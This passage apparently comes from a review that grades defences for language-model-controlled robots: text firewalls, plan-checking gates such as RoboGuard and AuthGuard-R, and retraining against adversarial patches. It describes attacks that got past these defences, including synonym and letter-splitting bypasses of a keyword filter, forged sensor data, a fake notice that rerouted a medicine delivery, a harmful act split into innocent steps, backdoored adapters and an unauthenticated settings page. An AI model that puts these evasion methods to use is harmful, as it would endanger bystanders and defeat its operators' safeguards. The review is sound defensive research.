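All six prompts were tested only against fixed attacks, and only the model's output was measured. They did poorly even against ordinary safety phrases that nobody had optimised. Steinberg and Gal recommend solutions outside the prompt, such as voice authentication, but did not test them. Their results also apply to any defence that stops the robot when something looks suspicious, because an attacker who wants the robot to stop can trigger the defence on purpose.

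### A firewall for text from cameras and microphones

The next defence is a firewall that checks incoming text before the planner reads it. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested it on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, running the widely used robot middleware ROS 2. The robot reads a label or hears a command and drives to zone A or zone B. The attacker tries to send it to B instead of A. Without the firewall, three standard injections succeeded 83.5% of the time on average across five models released between 2024 and 2026.

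Testing one style of injection isn't enough. Without defences, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both from 2024, never followed an injection that plainly told them to disregard their instructions, but always followed one that imitated the formatting of a system message or a prompt template.

The firewall first checks text against fixed rules. It immediately blocks any text that mentions both zones, sends other text containing suspicious keywords or imitation system messages to a second language model to classify, and passes everything else straight to the planner. If the second model fails to respond, the firewall blocks the text.

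The firewall stopped every known attack pattern. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised texts for an attacker who knew the rules and ran each one 30 times on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. The texts achieved the attacker's goal in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%. That average is misleading because all the successes came from two texts, and an attacker who found either one would succeed far more often. One used a synonym that was missing from the keyword list and worked all 30 times. The other broke the command into separate letters and worked 28 times.

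Three of the 17 failed attacks got past the firewall and failed only because the planner did not follow them, though a different planner might have. Eleven of the texts that the firewall blocked came from three categories that the two-zone rule stopped completely, and a simplified version of the rules, tested earlier, had let through 52.6% of attacks. The protection therefore depends heavily on a rule that an attacker can avoid by not mentioning zone A.

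The same rule probably causes false stops that the test could not reveal. The firewall blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but with so small a sample, the true rate of false stops could still be as high as about 14%. More importantly, each of the 20 commands named only one zone, and the rule would block an ordinary order to carry a box from zone A to zone B.

A better second model would not have stopped the two successful texts, because neither triggered a rule and so neither reached it. Sending every message to the second model might have stopped them, but would have added a delay each time. Dorzhiev designed the disguised texts with the firewall's rules in mind, so the defence has the grade (adaptive attacks, simulation). This is a higher grade than masking's, even though the firewall scored worse, but the adaptive attack was only a short list written by hand, with no search.

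Attacks that contained no suspicious text bypassed the firewall. Dorzhiev published false LiDAR readings on the robot's internal network. Ordinary software then turned them into a description of nearby obstacles and put it in the planner's system prompt, through a channel the firewall didn't inspect. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 trials.

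Those 90 successes are less surprising than they sound, because the planner was following its instructions to avoid obstacles and the trials used fabricated readings with no live sensor feed to check them against. Dorzhiev also points out that anyone with this access could have sent commands directly to the wheels, and network authentication would block both attacks. The result mainly shows the limits of filtering language, since a list of false distances contains nothing for a text filter to recognise. A defence such as *AuthGuard-R* (2026) uses signed missions to check where an order came from, so it does not have to recognise hostile wording.

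### Separate model calls in robot teams

In a robot team, hostile text read by one robot can affect the others. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied this in a simulated household, AI2-THOR, using GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The model receives every robot's observations in a single call and chooses an action for each robot. The researchers added a false contamination notice to the observations of one robot, Alice, to get a mug and an egg broken while the team put food in the fridge.

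In five initial runs, the other robot, Bob, took part in breaking things every time, although his observations had not been tampered with. The model often assigned the damage to Bob and kept Alice on the fridge task, so a monitor that watched only Alice, the robot under attack, would have detected little wrong.

The defence gives each robot its own call containing only its own observations. Bob behaved harmfully in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. That comparison is weak on its own, because if the change had no effect, all three harmful runs would still fall in the shared-call group by chance one time in twelve. The initial runs make it more convincing, as do five runs with three robots in which neither of Alice's teammates did anything harmful. Separate calls also remove the most direct route from Alice's observations to Bob's actions.

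Separate calls do not protect Alice. Over the same runs, the share of the attacker's two goals that the team achieved fell only from 90% to 50%, because Alice still obeyed the notice she had read. When both robots received the notice, Bob did harm in every run, with or without separate calls. The share of the food-moving task that the team finished fell from 80% to 60%, although five runs are too few to tell whether separate calls caused this.

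The robots also share a task planner and a memory, which the defence left in place. Nagaraja and colleagues wrote twelve new injections to exploit them. The first seven targeted the shared list of subtasks. Each corrupted the list in its single run, but Bob stuck to his original task. The next four targeted the shared memory, again with one run each. The false story stayed in memory for up to 29 steps and once made Bob wait, but he broke nothing. These eleven failures are weak evidence of how often the attacks would fail, because a single failed run is compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%.

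The twelfth injection presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food that Bob was carrying. It worked in an exploratory run, so the team repeated it five times. The story entered the shared memory in all five repetitions and Bob's stated reasons in four, but he broke the egg in only one. He did so after finishing his real task, when he had only the attacker's suggestion left to act on. Ending each robot's run as soon as its task is complete might prevent this, but nobody has tested that. The defence's grade is (adaptive attacks, simulation), with the weakness that most of the adaptive attacks were tried only once.

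The order of the robots in a shared prompt also seemed to matter. Text in Alice's observations affected robots listed after her, while text in the last robot's observations never affected those listed before it. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore recommend putting the robots that handle untrusted text last. The model receives the whole prompt before it writes any action, so their explanation, that it has already chosen Alice's action when it reaches the text meant for Bob, can't be right as stated. The real cause is unknown, so the ordering is an easy precaution that might not carry over to another model. When only Bob received the notice, Alice was unaffected, but the pair still did not finish the task in any of the five runs.

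### A warning combined with memory and a distance check

*SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024) combined several defences for a simulated robot that GPT-4o steered around a room in search of a red can. One was a warning to the model that its instructions might come from an attacker. Another was a memory of the previous step, which helped the model detect instructions that contradicted its recent observations. A fixed rule also checked each forward movement against the LiDAR readings and rejected it if it would leave the robot too close to an obstacle. The model then had up to three more attempts.

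The attacks were misleading sentences added to the user's instructions during the task, such as an order to turn away on seeing the can. A run scored 1 if the robot reached the can. Otherwise, it scored at most 0.6 if the robot ran out of time and at most 0.3 if it crashed, with lower scores for shorter runs. The study measured performance with and without the attack, each with and without the defence, so the attack's effect can be separated from how well the robot navigates in general.

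| Obstacles in the room | Undefended: no attack → attack | Loss | SafeEmbodAI: no attack → attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 → 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.00 → 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Still | 0.71 → 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.76 → 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Moving | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Still and moving | 0.30 → 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.44 | 0.20 |

The paper's headline result is a 267% improvement under attack in the room with both kinds of obstacle, where the score rose from 0.12 to 0.44. Much of the defence's apparent security benefit is better navigation. In that room, the defended robot scored more than twice as high as the undefended one even without an attack, and the attack lowered both scores by about the same number of points. The defence clearly reduced the damage only when all the obstacles were still. With moving obstacles, the attack took away more than half of the defended robot's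 score, compared with less than a third of the undefended robot's.

With the defence on, the model flagged an attack in 32% to 53% of steps, compared with 0% to 19% without it. These are shares of all steps, including any without an attack, so they don't measure the share of attacks detected. In the empty room with no attack, the defence used about 37% more text per completed run, which adds to the cost of each task.

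SafeEmbodAI is graded (fixed attacks, simulation) and acknowledges that its defence did not eliminate the threat. It tested the warning, the memory and the distance check only together. The distance check would prevent a collision whatever caused the bad command, so it may have produced much of the improvement even if the model recognised no attacks.

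## Testing gates that check a plan before the robot moves

The distance check in SafeEmbodAI is a simple example of a gate. The planner proposes an action, such as driving forward, and a separate program checks it against a rule about the robot's current surroundings, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. The gate computes a function S(s, a) of the current state s and the proposed action a, which equals 1 when the rules allow the action and 0 when they don't. The robot moves only if S(s, a) = 1.

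A gate checks the planned action and ignores the text that led to it, so it doesn't need to recognise hostile wording. But someone has to write rules that cover the dangerous cases, and the gate needs an accurate description of the scene. A program can't directly test a rule like "Do not harm anyone", so much of the work in building a gate goes into translating such rules into conditions it can test.

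### How RoboGuard turns a written rule into a check

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a gate that does this translation while the robot is working. Beforehand, the operator writes safety rules in ordinary English and lists the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

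The robot's mapping software keeps a graph of the surroundings. Some of its points are regions the robot can drive to and others are objects, including people. The links show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object. For every check, a language model reads the rules and the graph and reasons about what each rule forbids in this particular place. It writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen in a sequence of actions. A ban on entering region 1 looks like this:

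G(!goto(region_1))

G means "always" and ! means "not". A rule against blocking a doorway has to let the robot pass through but not stay, which takes a second operator, F, for "eventually":

G(goto(door) → F(!goto(door)))

RoboGuard joins the constraints from all n rules into one formula, and a plan has to satisfy every part of it:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The second stage uses no language model. A program converts φ_safe into a state machine, a chart of permitted and forbidden situations, and steps through it one planned action at a time. A plan that finishes in a permitted state passes unchanged. Otherwise the gate substitutes a corrected plan. Ravichandran and colleagues say the corrected plan follows the original as far as safety allows, but in a conflict their published algorithm returns only the safety constraints, so the corrected plan may omit the user's task entirely.

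In one demonstration, an attacker tells the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contains no people at first, so RoboGuard writes no constraints and lets the robot explore. Once the mapping software adds a person to the map, RoboGuard writes a constraint that keeps the robot from driving towards them.

The model that writes RoboGuard's constraints never receives the user's command, so a jailbreak in the command can't reach it. RoboGuard therefore avoids the usual problem of checkers that share the planner's weaknesses, even though GPT-4o filled both roles in the tests. However, the constraint-writing model does receive the map, and one of the planner's functions can update the map with a vision-language model's answer to a query about an object. Words on a sign might therefore enter the constraint-writing model's prompt. The tests didn't cover this route, since all their attacks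 came through the command.

### RoboGuard under fixed and adaptive jailbreaks

The simulated tests used seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone, each phrased in ten ways. Each attack ran with all 70 phrasings in three kinds of environment, for a total of 210 trials. The planner ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
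|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Role-play template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, run on the unprotected planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, given the gate's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, given the decisions and the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, given the decisions and the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, given all of these | – | 5.2% |

The paper's headline figure of "below 3%" comes from the first three attacks, which are fixed. The other four are adaptive. Against the best-informed attacker, the rate was 5.2% (about 11 of 210 trials), still far below 92.3%.

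RoboPAIR's adaptive search was short, with five rounds and 15 model queries per attack, whereas the searches that broke defences for software agents ran for up to 800. Five rounds were still enough to defeat the unprotected planner in 92.3% of trials, so the attack was capable. A longer search against RoboGuard would show whether 5.2% is close to the highest success rate an attacker could reach.

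RoboGuard's designers proved that the second stage always returns a plan that satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. How well this protects people still depends on the first stage, where a language model interprets three short sentences to produce the constraints. The designers trace the remaining failures to this stage, where the model sometimes left out a constraint or got one wrong. In some trials, for instance, it had to realise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. In a separate test in office environments, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.3% with step-by-step reasoning, 12.8% without it, and 25.7% when the model's output was also made more random.

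The team then tested RoboGuard on a real Jackal robot, which built its map as it drove. RoboPAIR's requests produced unsafe behaviour in all 35 trials without the gate and in none with it. The upper bound on the true rate of unsafe behaviour with the gate is about 8% if all 35 trials count as independent, or about 35% if only the seven behaviours do. The robot result is therefore compatible with the 2.3% from simulation. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the difference to harder scenes in the simulator.

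The planner completed all ten safe tasks with and without the gate, both in simulation and on the robot. But the tasks included counting chairs and finding somewhere to sit, which don't come close to breaking any of the three rules, so they were unlikely to cause false stops. Each check takes one model query and about 4,300 tokens (pieces of text). Readers can estimate the price of a check from these figures, but not how long the robot waits for it.

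RoboGuard earns two grades, (adaptive attacks, simulation) and (fixed attacks, moving robot).

### SafeGate and RoboSafe

SafeGate acts earlier, before a plan exists. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. A language model reads the command and lists its hazards, considering the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The next stage matches each hazard to an entry in a library that the team based on a safety standard for personal care robots. Fixed rules then determine the outcome. The gate rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. It requests help if an important fact is missing or the library has no matching entry. Otherwise it authorises the command, together with a "contract" of conditions that a monitor checks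 before and after each action.

With GPT-4o as its language model, SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and accepted 77 of 83 safe ones. It also accepted none of 30 hazardous commands in a household simulator. No attacker had disguised any of the commands in these tests. SafeGate's language model reads the user's words, so if a jailbreak made it leave a hazard off the list, the fixed rules would have nothing to reject. Obi and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but they describe the outcome only in general terms. The grade is (no attack, simulation).

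*RoboSafe* (2025) tested its gate against a jailbreak. Before each action, a second vision-language model writes short logical checks in code, using the camera image, the recent steps and a memory of similar cases. One check might stop the robot from switching on a microwave with a fork inside. Other checks apply over time. If the robot has turned on a stove and not turned it off within a set number of steps, the gate adds the missing action to the plan.

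The jailbreak was a role-play prompt from BadRobot, used without changes. Across three planners running on GPT-4o in simulation, it led to the hazardous outcome in an average of 86.9% of tasks without a defence and 5.2% with RoboSafe. RoboSafe also reduced success on safe tasks from 96.2% to 89.0%. ThinkSafe, the model-based filter from SafeAgentBench, was almost as effective against the jailbreak, at 7.4%, but the planners completed only 24.1% of safe tasks with it. RoboSafe was much less effective on long tasks in which the danger depends on timing. The planners produced a safe plan for 37% of these with RoboSafe, compared with 10% without it.

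*RoboSafe* says its gate resists jailbreaks because it reasons from what the robot observes, independently of the jailbreak prompt. However, the checking model also receives the user's instruction, so an adaptive attacker could write one text that misleads both the checking model and the planning model. On a real arm, the gate halted two hazardous tasks, one with a knife and one with a wooden block, but neither involved a jailbreak. RoboSafe's grade is (fixed attacks, simulation).

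### A safe route to the wrong station

These three gates check for danger, but a robot can disobey its user without endangering anyone. The main example in *AuthGuard-R*, from September 2026, is a hospital delivery. An operator asks a robot to take a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 by 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and that packages should go to Station 103, and the planner changes the destination. The new route involves no collision or speeding, so a safety gate may accept every step even though the medicine is going to the wrong nurses.

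AuthGuard-R adds a second check. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, regions, limits and expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it with a digital signature. Let Π_M(s, t) be the set of actions that mission M permits in state s at time t. The robot carries out action a only if

S(s, a) = 1 and a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

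so an action must be safe in the current state and must also belong to the signed mission. Delivery to Station 103 passes the first test and fails the second.

Every value that reaches the planner is labelled with its source: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model output. Only certain sources can change each field of the mission. Normally, only the operator or a supervisor can change the destination, while a trusted sensor may update the robot's position. Text from the camera can help the planner navigate but can't change the destination, even if it looks official. The label doesn't indicate whether a value is true. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

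This is stricter than giving the whole prompt one level of trust, since a single prompt may contain the operator's order, a sign and the planner's own guesses. It partly resembles CaMeL, which fixes a software agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, but here the planner may keep changing its plan within the mission's limits.

The notice can still delay the medicine, which is all that some attackers would want. If the planner keeps choosing Station 103, the gate rejects each attempt and the medicine is not delivered until someone intervenes.

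The designers tested the gate on two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025 and Qwen2.5 7B from 2024. They injected text meant to change the destination, the object, the permitted area and other parts of the mission.

| Planner | Attack text | Deviations proposed | Deviations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed templates | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten after each reply | 12 of 60 | 12 |
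| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed templates | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten after each reply | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

In the other 131 trials, the planner didn't propose a deviation, so they provide no evidence about the gate. The trials used no simulator or robot. Software converted each planner's reply into a standard format, and the gate returned a verdict.

The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gate compares a proposed destination with the signed one, and a program that rejects Station 103 once will reject it every time. The greater risk is a mission that leaves something out, which happened during development. The designers meant one robot to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, and the gate accepted an unjustified return. When they added the condition and replayed the action, the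 gate rejected it.

In a smaller test to isolate the benefit of the second check, the designers wrote eleven actions that were physically safe but outside the mission. A safety gate alone accepted all eleven, while the two checks together rejected them all and accepted all seven legitimate actions. With only seven tested, the true rate of false stops could be as high as 35%.

The attacking model rewrote its attacks using only the planner's replies, and never used the gate's verdicts to look for a way past the gate. The grade for the 240 trials is therefore (fixed attacks, model output only), although *AuthGuard-R* describes the rewritten attacks as adaptive.

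### What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

The stronger case for AuthGuard-R rests on its proofs. The main one shows that if the program checks the mission's fields correctly, then

P(gate accepts an unauthorised action) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

A hash collision occurs when two different missions produce the same digital fingerprint. Modern cryptography makes both events extremely unlikely, even if the attacker controls everything the planner writes. The other proofs also depend on certain conditions.

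| Guarantee | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Every accepted action belongs to the signed mission | The checking program is correct, and each command does what its standard description says |
| Signs, speech and model output can't change a protected field | Software gives every value the right source label |
| Nobody can reuse a finished or cancelled mission | The record of used missions survives a crash and never reverts to an older copy |
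| A mission signed for one robot fails on another | Each robot has a trustworthy record of its own identity |
| Every executed action is both authorised and safe | The separate safety gate is correct, and the robot knows its true state |

None of the proofs shows that the mission is what the operator meant. If an operator confirms the wrong station, the robot will deliver there. A robot that registers its location as Room 101 when it is in Room 103 can also pass every check and deliver the medicine to the wrong room. RoboGuard's proof has the same limit because it covers only the constraints that the language model wrote, not the ones it missed.

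### Harm assembled from innocent steps

A series of actions can cause harm even when each action is harmless on its own. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Blindfold that exploits this. A planner might refuse an order to destroy someone's phone, so the attacker instead asks for a series of everyday movements that leaves the phone in an oven, with extra steps to hide the purpose. A jailbroken model on the attacker's own computer works out the series in advance, so the attacker needs only one attempt on the robot.

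Huang and colleagues tested Blindfold in simulation on eight models released between 2023 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A safeguard made of extra prompts checked both the request and the resulting plan. More than 80% of the attacks got past it on every model. Their "attack success rate" counts only attacks that get past the checks, and a second figure gives the share of those that achieve the physical result. The rate that matters to a bystander is the product of the two:

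P(harm) = P(attack passes the checks) × P(result achieved, given that it passes)

If 80% passed and half of those worked, for example, the attack would cause harm in 40% of trials.

The team also adapted a formal-verification method to robots and found that it gave only limited protection. RoboGuard's state machine steps through the whole plan, but it can reject a sequence of actions only if some constraint forbids the combination, and none of RoboGuard's three rules plainly covers putting a phone in an oven. Limits on an arm's speed and force wouldn't prevent this either, because the arm can put the phone in gently.

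A signed mission that didn't include the phone or the oven would block the sequence. Signed missions work for a hospital robot with a few authorised operators. But the attacker in Blindfold gives orders to a robot in a public place such as a shopping centre, where the operator may want the robot to accept requests from anyone.

### False maps and altered settings

An attacker who can change a gate's description of the scene may get a dangerous plan accepted without disguising it. In RoboGuard's demonstration, the gate wrote no constraints to protect people while the map contained no people. Deleting a person from the map could leave the gate without those constraints again, and the proof would still hold because the plan would satisfy every constraint that existed.

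Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. Their best-informed attackers could read the map but not change it, so the 5.2% doesn't cover attacks that falsify it. RIPA's false obstacle data showed that forging a robot's picture of its surroundings is feasible. To test RoboGuard against a false map, an engineer could remove a person from the map or move a restricted area, repeat the ordinary commands, and count how many accepted plans would be dangerous in the real room.

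Attackers can also target a robot's settings. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot with a camera, microphones and a moving head. They first tried eleven handwritten prompt injections, and the robot's language model resisted them all. They then turned to the web page where owners edit the robot's personality, which required no password. Through it they replaced the model's standing instructions, first from the robot's host computer and then from another device on the same Wi-Fi network. Each change took less than two seconds and survived a restart, and the robot began answering in French in one case and Spanish in the other.

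Even after eleven failed injections, the true success rate could still be as high as 24%, and Akingbola and colleagues don't claim that the model is secure. They show that the attacker didn't have to defeat it. They also looked for the same flaw in 59 public code repositories. Only 11 were real applications of this kind whose code they could verify, and 10 of those lacked authentication. The sample is small and consists of developers' projects, so it can't show how common the problem is in commercial robots.

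The Reachy Mini tests matter for anyone who installs a gate, although they did not involve one. RoboGuard stores its safety rules as text in a language model's instructions. If a page like the one in those tests gave access to the rules, an attacker could delete the rule against harming people without a jailbreak. AuthGuard-R would reject an edited mission because the signature would no longer match, but AuthGuard-R's own program and list of trusted keys would need protection too. A test of any gate should include an attempt to change its rules from another device on the network, without a password.

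### A second model that checks each command

An attacker may also tamper with the model that writes the robot's commands. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, planted backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that developers download to customise a model. When the user's order contained a certain ordinary phrase, the model issued the wrong movement, such as a left turn when the user had asked the robot to go forward. The command had the correct format, so the control software accepted it. Across four small models from 2024 and 2025, the backdoor worked in 83% of trials on average, while the models handled more than 93% of normal orders correctly.

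The defence uses another language model, Llama 3 8B from 2024, as a gate. The model receives the user's order and the proposed command, and blocks the command if their meanings differ. The two catalogues disagree about this defence, and Gong and colleagues correctly describe it as comparing meaning rather than structure. The gate reduced the backdoor's success rate from 83% to 20%.

The check also raised the delay between order and movement from under one second to eight or nine seconds. A car that kept moving at half a metre per second would cover at least four metres in that time. Because the cars in these tests had only four basic movements, an ordinary program that looked for direction words might catch many of the same errors almost instantly, though it would struggle with more varied orders.

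The second model helps because it doesn't contain the backdoor. That advantage could disappear if the developer customised both models with files from the same source. Xie and Wei-Kocsis didn't train the backdoors to get past the checker, and they ran the system in a simple simulator and on a small robot car, so the grade is (fixed attacks, moving robot).

### Incomplete rules and false stops

RoboGuard did much worse when Obi and colleagues tested it on their own commands. It accepted 39 of the 100 unsafe commands and 28 of the 30 hazardous ones in the household simulator, though none were disguised. One command was to fetch a bottle from the fridge for someone in a bedroom, with no mention of what the bottle contained. Such a command breaks no written rule, and RoboGuard cannot ask for clarification.

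The comparison favours SafeGate, because the same team wrote the commands and SafeGate's first library of hazards. RoboGuard's designers had tested it on a wheeled robot with a detailed map and a planner's proposed actions. Even so, the gap between these results and the 2.3% attack rate in RoboGuard's original tests shows that a low attack rate is weak evidence of how a gate handles hazards its rules don't mention.

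To handle gaps in its rules, SafeGate asks a person whenever it finds a hazard that its library doesn't cover. This works only if its language model detects the hazard. When commands were too ambiguous to judge and asking was the right response, SafeGate asked only 28% of the time. GPT-4o, given a simple instruction to accept, reject or ask, asked 91% of the time, but it also questioned 48% of the safe commands.

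The retest also revealed false stops that had not appeared in RoboGuard's ten easy tasks. RoboGuard blocked 21 of the 83 safe commands, and SafeGate held up 6, rejecting 2 and asking about 4. At those rates, a robot that receives 200 safe commands a day would be interrupted about 50 times with RoboGuard and 14 times with SafeGate, and people who face 50 interruptions a day may well switch the gate off.

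An attacker could make a gate reject more safe plans. For example, adding a phantom person to RoboGuard's map could make it treat an empty corridor as off limits. Tests with a forged map should therefore count the safe plans that the gate rejects as well as the dangerous ones it accepts.

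## Testing defences for models that turn images directly into motion

A gate such as RoboGuard needs a plan written in recognisable steps, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model may never produce one. OpenVLA, the 2024 model that most of this research attacks, turns each camera image into only a few numbers that move the gripper slightly. A gate can compare those numbers with a speed limit or a forbidden zone, but a two-centimetre movement doesn't show whether the arm is heading for the right bowl.

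The model then receives a new image and chooses the next movement. In LIBERO, the set of simulated arm tasks that most of these studies use, the shortest tasks allow up to 220 steps and the longest up to 520. Small errors accumulate over so many steps. If each step carries a chance e of a mistake from which the arm can't recover, then over T steps

P(task succeeds) = (1 − e)ᵀ

If each step had a 0.1% chance of an error that made the task fail, the arm would complete about 80% of 220-step tasks but only 59% of 520-step tasks. An attacker therefore doesn't need to cause a large error at any one step. Li and colleagues' survey of vision-language-action (VLA) safety describes an attack called SilentDrift, which adds tiny deviations to the batch of movements that a VLA model predicts at once. The arm gradually moves off course while the high-level plan stays the same.

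Text can also mislead VLA models, but an adversarial patch is only a coloured pattern, with no text for a text mask or firewall to detect.

A guard trained to recognise danger while the robot is working can substitute for checking a plan. *RedVLA* (2026) tested such a guard in LIBERO. On tasks like those in its training, the guard cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 90.9% to 31.4% and lowered clean task success by about 4 percentage points. On two tasks left out of its training, it cut ASR from 98.3% to 46.7% and lowered clean task success by 10 points. A robot that often receives new tasks would therefore get less protection and lose more clean task success.

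### What a printed patch does to an undefended arm

Early patch attacks on VLA models assumed that the attacker could study the robot's whole run in advance. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker only the first few frames. The attacker must use these frames and information from inside the model to compute a single patch that stays in place for the rest of the task.

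The team printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it facing the overhead camera in the workspace of a real ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of 50 trials without the patch and 12% with it. The success rate for moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. These drops are much too large to be due to chance, although the fixed, front-facing patch made the attack easier than it would be in a cluttered room.

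In LIBERO, a patch computed from 30 frames had an average attack success rate of 81.0%. Wang and colleagues count every failed task as a successful attack, but other teams found that OpenVLA fails about a quarter of LIBERO tasks with no patch in view. The patch itself therefore probably accounts for closer to 55 or 60 percentage points.

The same study tested two defences that need little computation and process the image before the model receives it. JPEG compression lowered the average ASR to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%. With compression, the patch still succeeded at least 69% of the time in each of LIBERO's four task sets. Chang and colleagues found that compression removed most of the effect of invisible noise, which consists entirely of the fine detail that compression discards. A large, boldly coloured patch mostly survives compression. Stronger blurring would remove more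 of the patch, but also details that the robot needs to pick things up.

### Retraining the part that reads images

A VLA model first passes each image through a visual encoder, which turns regions of the picture into lists of numbers that the rest of the model uses. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack this stage with a patch called EDPA, which pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal output for the same scene. Their defence retrains the encoder to give nearly the same output with or without a patch. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the retrained one, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch, the training minimises

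½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term preserves the robot's normal behaviour, and the second makes the encoder ignore the patch. During training, the program keeps computing patches against the current encoder and regularly restarts from random noise, so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore just one pattern.

The retraining helped OpenVLA much more on short tasks than on long ones. With an EDPA patch in view, the undefended model failed every task, while the retrained model failed 39% of the tasks in LIBERO's Spatial set and 91% in its Long set. Xu and colleagues don't report computing new patches against the finished encoder, and such patches might raise the failure rates.

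A different kind of patch defeated it almost completely. When a VLA model chooses a movement, it gives some parts of the image more weight than others, and these weights are called attention. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) computed patches that draw attention to themselves, leaving the gripper and the target object with little influence on the movement. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same attack and an earlier version of the same defence, called SARF.

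Both defences start with two copies of the model. One copy stays unchanged and receives clean images. The other receives the same images with a patch added, and training adjusts its encoder until its attention matches that of the first copy. VLAGuard combines four measures of mismatch:

L = L_attention + 0.5 L_features + 0.3 L_geometry + 0.3 L_time

L_attention compares where the two copies attend when choosing a movement. L_features compares the encoders' outputs, L_geometry compares the structure of the objects the command mentions, and L_time compares how attention shifts from one step to the next. SARF has only the first three terms. Neither defence adds computation once the robot is running.

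The table gives OpenVLA's average failure rate over the four LIBERO task sets. SARF's paper supplies the first three columns of figures.

| Patch in view | No defence | Retraining by Xu and colleagues | SARF | VLAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| Random pattern | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% | 25.7% |
| Attention-drawing patch | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% | 25.9% |

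A random pattern doubles the undefended model's failures, so part of any patch's effect comes from adding something unfamiliar to the image. All three kinds of retraining nearly eliminate that part. Only SARF and VLAGuard also work against the computed patches, and they barely reduce task success on clean images.

For the last row, both teams recomputed the attention-drawing patch against the defended model, with full access to it, which makes the attack adaptive. The same search defeated the undefended model every time, but the new patch was barely more harmful to VLAGuard than a random pattern. The defence may be that good, but the recomputed patch was still designed to capture attention, which is what the training was meant to block. An informed attacker would probably try something else, such as pushing the predicted movement directly in the wrong direction. Yin and Zhang tested patches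 of that type but report recomputing only their own.

Some of the published figures also need checking. When Zhang and colleagues left the attention term out of SARF, failures on the Spatial set rose from 17.0% to 87.5%, which suggests that most of SARF's protection comes from this term. *VLAGuard* reports the same 87.5% for its own defence, which has an extra term, and lists it alongside averages for all four task sets. Several neighbouring figures also match to the decimal, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. *VLAGuard* also reports a 54.0% failure rate for Xu and colleagues' defence on long tasks with an EDPA patch, but the original paper reports 91.2%.

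VLAGuard's best-known result comes from 2,000 trials on a real PiPER arm. The tasks were picking and placing, opening a drawer, sorting a cube, pouring liquid and stacking cubes, with 100 trials of each task in each of four conditions. The undefended model succeeded in 71.6% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed one. With the patch present, Xu and colleagues' retraining raised success to 40.6% and VLAGuard raised it to 67.4%. Yin and Zhang varied the viewpoint, lighting, distance and position of the objects, which covers much of what Liu and colleagues ask for in physical tests.

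However, only 500 of the 2,000 trials used VLAGuard, and all of those included a patch, so its effect on the arm's normal work is unknown. SARF's paper reports a similar improvement on the same type of arm, from 23.0% to 65.0% over three tasks, but this isn't independent confirmation. The two papers share some authors and have identical cube-stacking results for the three conditions they have in common, so they probably used some of the same trials.

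### Comparing the image with the robot's own joints

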